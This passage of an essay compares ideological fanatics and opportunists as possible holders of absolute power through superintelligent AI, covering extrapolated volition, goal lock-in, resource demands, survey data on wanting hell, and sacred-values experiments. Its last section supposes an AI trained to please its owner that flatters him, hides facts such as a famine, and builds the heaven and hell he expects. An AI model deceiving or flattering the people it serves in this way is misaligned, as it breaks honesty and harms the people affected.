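| Demands on the world | Often all of it | Depends on the doctrine | Small | Possibly all of it |
| Wish for permanence | Strong | Weak | Wants to stay safe | Wants to rule forever |

### Why a fanatic might never change

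Some researchers have hoped that AI could serve what people would want on reflection instead of what they ask for now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called this coherent extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew more, thought for longer and were more the person he wished to be. Yudkowsky meant the idea for humanity as a whole, but a dictator might apply it only to himself.

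Althaus and co-authors doubt that this would cure a fanatic. A religious fanatic may wish he were more devout, not more open-minded, and he may consider it heresy to think new knowledge could improve on God's word. They imagine a theocrat who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. They suspect he would rather have the world changed to fit his beliefs.

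This argument is stronger about what the theocrat would choose than about his extrapolated volition, meaning what he would want after learning the truth. That might be quite humane even if he hated the idea of learning it. But with absolute power, he would decide whether anyone consulted his extrapolated volition, so his present attitude could determine the outcome.

Fanatics also have a clear motive to lock in their goals. Someone who is certain that his doctrine is right will see any later departure from it, including his own, as a mistake. If he thinks that losing his faith would damn him, he may ask his AI to make sure he never loses it. An opportunist may want to guarantee that nobody can ever remove him, but he has less reason to fear that his tastes will change over a thousand years.

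Trade is harder for fanatics too. The Forethought essay calls two sets of values resource-compatible when the same resources can satisfy both. People who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could build a society that was both blissful and wise. But Althaus and co-authors point out that no arrangement could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews, because Nazi doctrine required the elimination of the Jews. Similar doctrines don't necessarily make trade easier. In one Forethought example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

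A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols had committed enormous atrocities for conquest, without much ideology. He wrote that abolishing fanaticism would stop the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. Althaus and co-authors replied that pure conquerors have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and would in principle be open to reflection, trade and compromise. The early Mongol Empire did tolerate many religions. But Genghis Khan may have come to believe that heaven had granted him the right to rule the world, so he is an uncertain example of a conqueror without an ideology.

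Opportunists have accepted deals to give up power. In September 1994, Raoul Cédras, the general who had led Haiti since a coup three years earlier, agreed to step down when American troops were already on their way to invade. He went into exile in Panama, and the United States agreed to rent his houses. A ruler with a decisive strategic advantage would have less reason to accept such a deal, because he would have nobody to fear and could take most of what others might offer him.

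### How much of the world would each type want?

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that people might reduce the danger from powerful AI systems by building ones whose demands for resources could be easily satisfied. Althaus and co-authors cite Shulman for the related point that people's moral wants tend to require more resources than their selfish ones. Most egoists would be happy with a galaxy or two and wouldn't care about the rest. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would see every unused galaxy as a waste, and a fanatic may likewise want every part of the universe to conform to his doctrine.

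If an opportunist has even slight goodwill towards other people, great wealth could make him generous. Suppose that when he already spends r units of resources on himself, one more unit is worth 100 ÷ r to him, while a unit spent on other people is always worth 0.1. He spends on himself until the two values are equal:

100 ÷ r = 0.1, so r = 1,000

If the opportunist controls 1,000 units, he gives nothing away. With a million, he still keeps 1,000 and gives away the other 99.9%, though he is no kinder than before. An ideologue who valued each unit devoted to his doctrine at 10, however many he had already used, would give nothing away in either case.

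The example works only if his selfish wants weaken as he satisfies them, and the Forethought essay explains why they might not. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to himself. He might also want grander monuments than a rival, in which case no fixed amount would be enough.

Billionaires provide some evidence, though their choices are very different from those of a ruler of the world. By the essay's figures, they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Many may plan to give more later, but people who have far more than they could consume have not turned mainly to helping others.

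Niyazov's rule suggests that an opportunist's wants can grow once he is secure. He put up a gold-plated statue of himself that turned to face the sun, and renamed January after himself and April after his mother. He required schools to teach a book of his thoughts and learner drivers to study it. None of this seems necessary for staying in power, and with control of a galaxy he might have wanted much more of it.

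### Would a secure dictator want a flourishing world?

Habryka gives the most optimistic account of what powerful people would do. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, he argues that much of what looks like evil in a dictator comes from the struggle to keep power. A ruler who depends on a small coalition has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whether he wants to or not. Putin probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. He presumably has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty much like other people's. Habryka expects that if Putin had nothing to fear and could learn anything he wanted, he would fill the world with happy people leading recognisably human lives.

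Habryka accepts that such a ruler might torture his enemies forever. But he argues that the ruler's real enemies are limited in number, while the good the ruler could do for others would grow with his resources. To outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims. Habryka also doubts that a ruler who wanted admirers or servants would create beings that suffer. He gives the example of cattle, where the most efficient way to produce meat would be to grow muscle and fat without a mind, so someone who wanted only meat would have no use for a suffering cow.

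This reasoning applies best to opportunists, because they often hurt people to stay in power and would have less reason to do so once they were safe. It applies less well to a ruler whose doctrine requires him to hurt people. Habryka thinks that competition for power keeps out most such fanatics, but many ideologues have won power anyway.

One reader replied to Habryka's essay that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake. A ruler like that would want victims who really suffered, so the comparison with cattle would fail. Another reader wondered whether such people want only the feeling of power, which an AI could perhaps give them without any victims. Habryka thought most people would refuse an artificial feeling of power, and he is probably right about someone who has spent his life acquiring the real thing.

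A selfish ruler might also do very little with the universe. The first reader imagined him storing most of its resources to prolong his own life and keeping only a small court, whose members lived or died as he pleased. Any cruelty would then affect a large share of the few people who existed. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, so descendants would fill the universe in time. But several Ottoman sultans had their own sons killed, and a ruler who expected to live forever might have even more reason to see his children as rivals.

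The victor might never reflect on his goals. According to the Forethought essay, most people today would probably reject the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their wiser selves undesirably alien. Many people suspect that long ethical reflection would lead them to give strangers the money they would have spent on their partner's birthday present, and few want to find out. Putin's extrapolated volition, meaning what he would want after ideal reflection, might be benevolent, but it would help nobody if he preferred to act on his current desires.

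A longer reply to Habryka, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, argued that the result could depend on the order in which a ruler learned things and changed himself. If Hitler first learned what had really caused Germany's problems, he might give up his antisemitism in embarrassment, but if he first gained the ability to alter his own mind, he might lock in his Nazi beliefs so that no later discovery could weaken them. Defenders of extrapolated volition can answer that a proper calculation would consider every order, but a real dictator would go through only one, which he would choose himself.

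The same user guessed that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others for no strategic reason even with godlike power, and added that people who don't care about others would see no reason to make themselves care. Another user estimated that about 1% of the population, and perhaps 10% of those who gain power, have more sadism than empathy. These are guesses, and much of the disagreement is about how common such people are, which nobody knows.

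Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme, eternal punishment and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% wanted hell to be created and also said, in separate questions, that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain and that it should last forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. Wanting hell to be created correlated about as strongly with sadism (0.25) as with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

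People who say in a survey that they want a hell to exist might never create one, and some may have been joking or reading carelessly. But the wish is common enough to weaken Habryka's view that very few people would misuse a secure position this badly. The correlations also give little reason to think the danger comes only from ideologues.

### What if most people pursued their own interests?

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which nobody aims at the overall good and most people look after themselves. Self-interest has worked surprisingly well for creating wealth. Few people in history have tried to make the whole world richer, but trade let people enrich one another while pursuing their own gain, as Adam Smith observed of the butcher, the brewer and the baker.

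The Forethought essay nevertheless concludes that self-interested people would probably miss most of the value the future could hold. Life might become far better than today, but selfish people would have no reason to create good lives that did not benefit them. They might even create bad ones, such as digital servants. The outlook improves if some people care about the good and can trade with the rest. For example, people with ordinary tastes could keep the Milky Way and let utilitarians have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

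Victory by a single opportunist would remove most of these benefits. Smith's butcher sells meat because he needs his customers' money, but a ruler with automated farms and factories would not need anyone's money or work. He might still give away what he did not want, but other people would depend on his goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard concentrated power as a major obstacle to moral trade because, with fewer people in charge, it is less likely that any of them holds the right values.

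### Arguments that could change a believer's mind

Ideologues' goals are easier to revise in one respect, because a doctrine usually rests on claims about the world that can turn out to be false. The Nazis said that Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918, and communists said that collective farms would produce more food. Facts can't refute a desire to dominate others, because it doesn't rest on any such claim.

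Boris Yeltsin, who had been a Communist official for two decades, visited a Houston supermarket in September 1989 and was astonished by how much it had on sale. His aide Lev Sukhanov later wrote that the visit destroyed what remained of Yeltsin's faith in communism. Yeltsin had already fallen out with the party's leaders, so he also had a political reason to lose his faith. Still, the full supermarket was good evidence against a doctrine that promises abundance, whereas it would have given an opportunist like Mobutu no reason to want power less.

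Habryka relies on this kind of correction, arguing that true beliefs are so useful that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep false ones about important matters. A reader replied that people can keep a belief after its original reasons are gone. A zealot may start by wanting sinners in hell because God wills it, and end up feeling that a just world has a hell in it. Learning that there was no God would then not change what he wants. This seems a realistic account of how people come to hate, so facts are more likely to sway a recent convert than someone who has fought for the cause for thirty years.

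The two types might therefore do better at different stages. Suppose that 20% of ideologues and 60% of opportunists would let an honest adviser question their goals, and that half of those ideologues but only a tenth of those opportunists would then change their goals. Overall, 10% of ideologues would change their goals, compared with 6% of opportunists, even though three times as large a share of opportunists would listen. This hypothetical example shows that willingness to reflect isn't enough if reflection gives a person no reason to change.

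Some doctrines also limit what a winner may do. Althaus and co-authors note that most Christians and Muslims would consider it blasphemy for humans to create a hell, because they believe judgement belongs to God alone. A doctrine can even require its champion to give up power. Sulla won a civil war, became dictator of Rome in 82 BC with no time limit, and had thousands of his enemies killed. He then rewrote the laws to strengthen the Senate, resigned within about three years and retired to the country. Historians disagree about his motives, but someone who wanted power for its own sake would hardly have given it up.

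A ruler who decides what his doctrine means can remove the limits it places on him. In January 1988 Khomeini declared that preserving the Islamic state took priority even over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. A limit is more likely to last if other people can enforce it, but then the ruler does not have absolute power.

### Money, apologies and sacred values

In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people reacted angrily to the idea of exchanging a sacred value for money but were sometimes willing to trade one sacred value for another. Some psychologists concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred", and that people would compromise on them if offered enough in return.

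Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tried this in a real conflict by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises they were offered. The researchers classified respondents as moral absolutists if they would reject such a compromise however much it benefited their people. 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees were absolutists.

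The researchers randomly divided each sample into three. One group considered a peace deal with a painful compromise, another the same deal with a material benefit added, and the last the same deal with a symbolic concession by the enemy. Each sample considered two sets of deals, including these:

| | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | America pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
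| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to Israel | America and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |

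The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among the settlers and students who weren't absolutists, but it increased both among absolutists in all three samples. Absolutists also reacted badly to versions in which the researchers added a promise of life free from war or violence.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, even though the researchers had designed them to add no practical value. They halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and that an absolutist refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters. If 30% of a group would otherwise have been intensely angry, halving the odds would still leave about 18% intensely angry.

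Leaders gave similar answers in interviews. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, recalls asking Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, about a peace deal without a right of return. Abu Marzouk refused, and became angry when Atran added American aid to the offer: "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." But he said an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important as a beginning. Binyamin Netanyahu said he could accept a compromise if the Palestinians sincerely recognised Israel and changed their textbooks. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, compared such interviews with surveys of the public to look for ways round these barriers to compromise.

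Other Hamas leaders suggested keeping the right of return as a principle while accepting an apology, the return of a token number of refugees, and compensation. They would apparently accept money as an admission of wrongdoing but not as payment for giving up the right. The leaders may have been posturing, as Atran acknowledges, and Hamas's military wing objected to any such peace. In October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people, so a conciliatory interview is a poor guide to what a movement will do later.

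These experiments are good evidence that some compromise is possible even over a sacred value, and that trying to buy off an ideologue as if he were an opportunist may make matters worse. They are weaker evidence that ideologues can change their goals. The refugees became less hostile to a deal, but the researchers did not find that the right of return had stopped being sacred to them.

The method would also work best before anyone had won. Ginges and colleagues studied people whose enemies still had something valuable to concede. After a total victory, the losers would have little left to concede, and a ruler could force them to make any apology he wanted. A rival who wanted an ideologue to accept limits on his power should therefore make the symbolic offer while still strong enough to withhold it.

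### Advisers who never disagree

Powerful people have always been able to surround themselves with flatterers. The Forethought essay observes that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. An AI trained to please its owner could flatter more thoroughly than a human, who may reveal the truth when his own life is in danger.

An ideologue with such an adviser would lose his best chance of changing his mind, because he would never hear that the facts his doctrine relied on were false. When Mao visited Xushui county in August 1958, early in the Great Leap Forward, local officials predicted such a large harvest that he wondered what people would do with the surplus grain. The famine that followed eventually forced him to retreat, but an AI that controlled everything a ruler saw could hide even a famine from him. Althaus and co-authors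 describe a worse possibility, in which an AI not only agrees with its owner's beliefs but makes them come true, perhaps by building the heaven and hell he expects to find.

An opportunist would have no doctrine for the AI to protect, but the AI might feed his vanity until he believed that he deserved everything he had taken and that nobody else was fit to rule. As Niyazov's book suggests, an opportunist could in this way acquire a doctrine after victory, with himself at its centre.

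Both the ideologue and the opportunist would have good reason to keep an honest adviser on practical matters while they still had enemies, since a leader who hears only good news may miss a plot. That reason would disappear once they were safe. The ideologue would have one reason left if he cared more about whether his doctrine was true than about feeling certain of it. The opportunist's only remaining reasons would be curiosity or whatever concern he had for other people.
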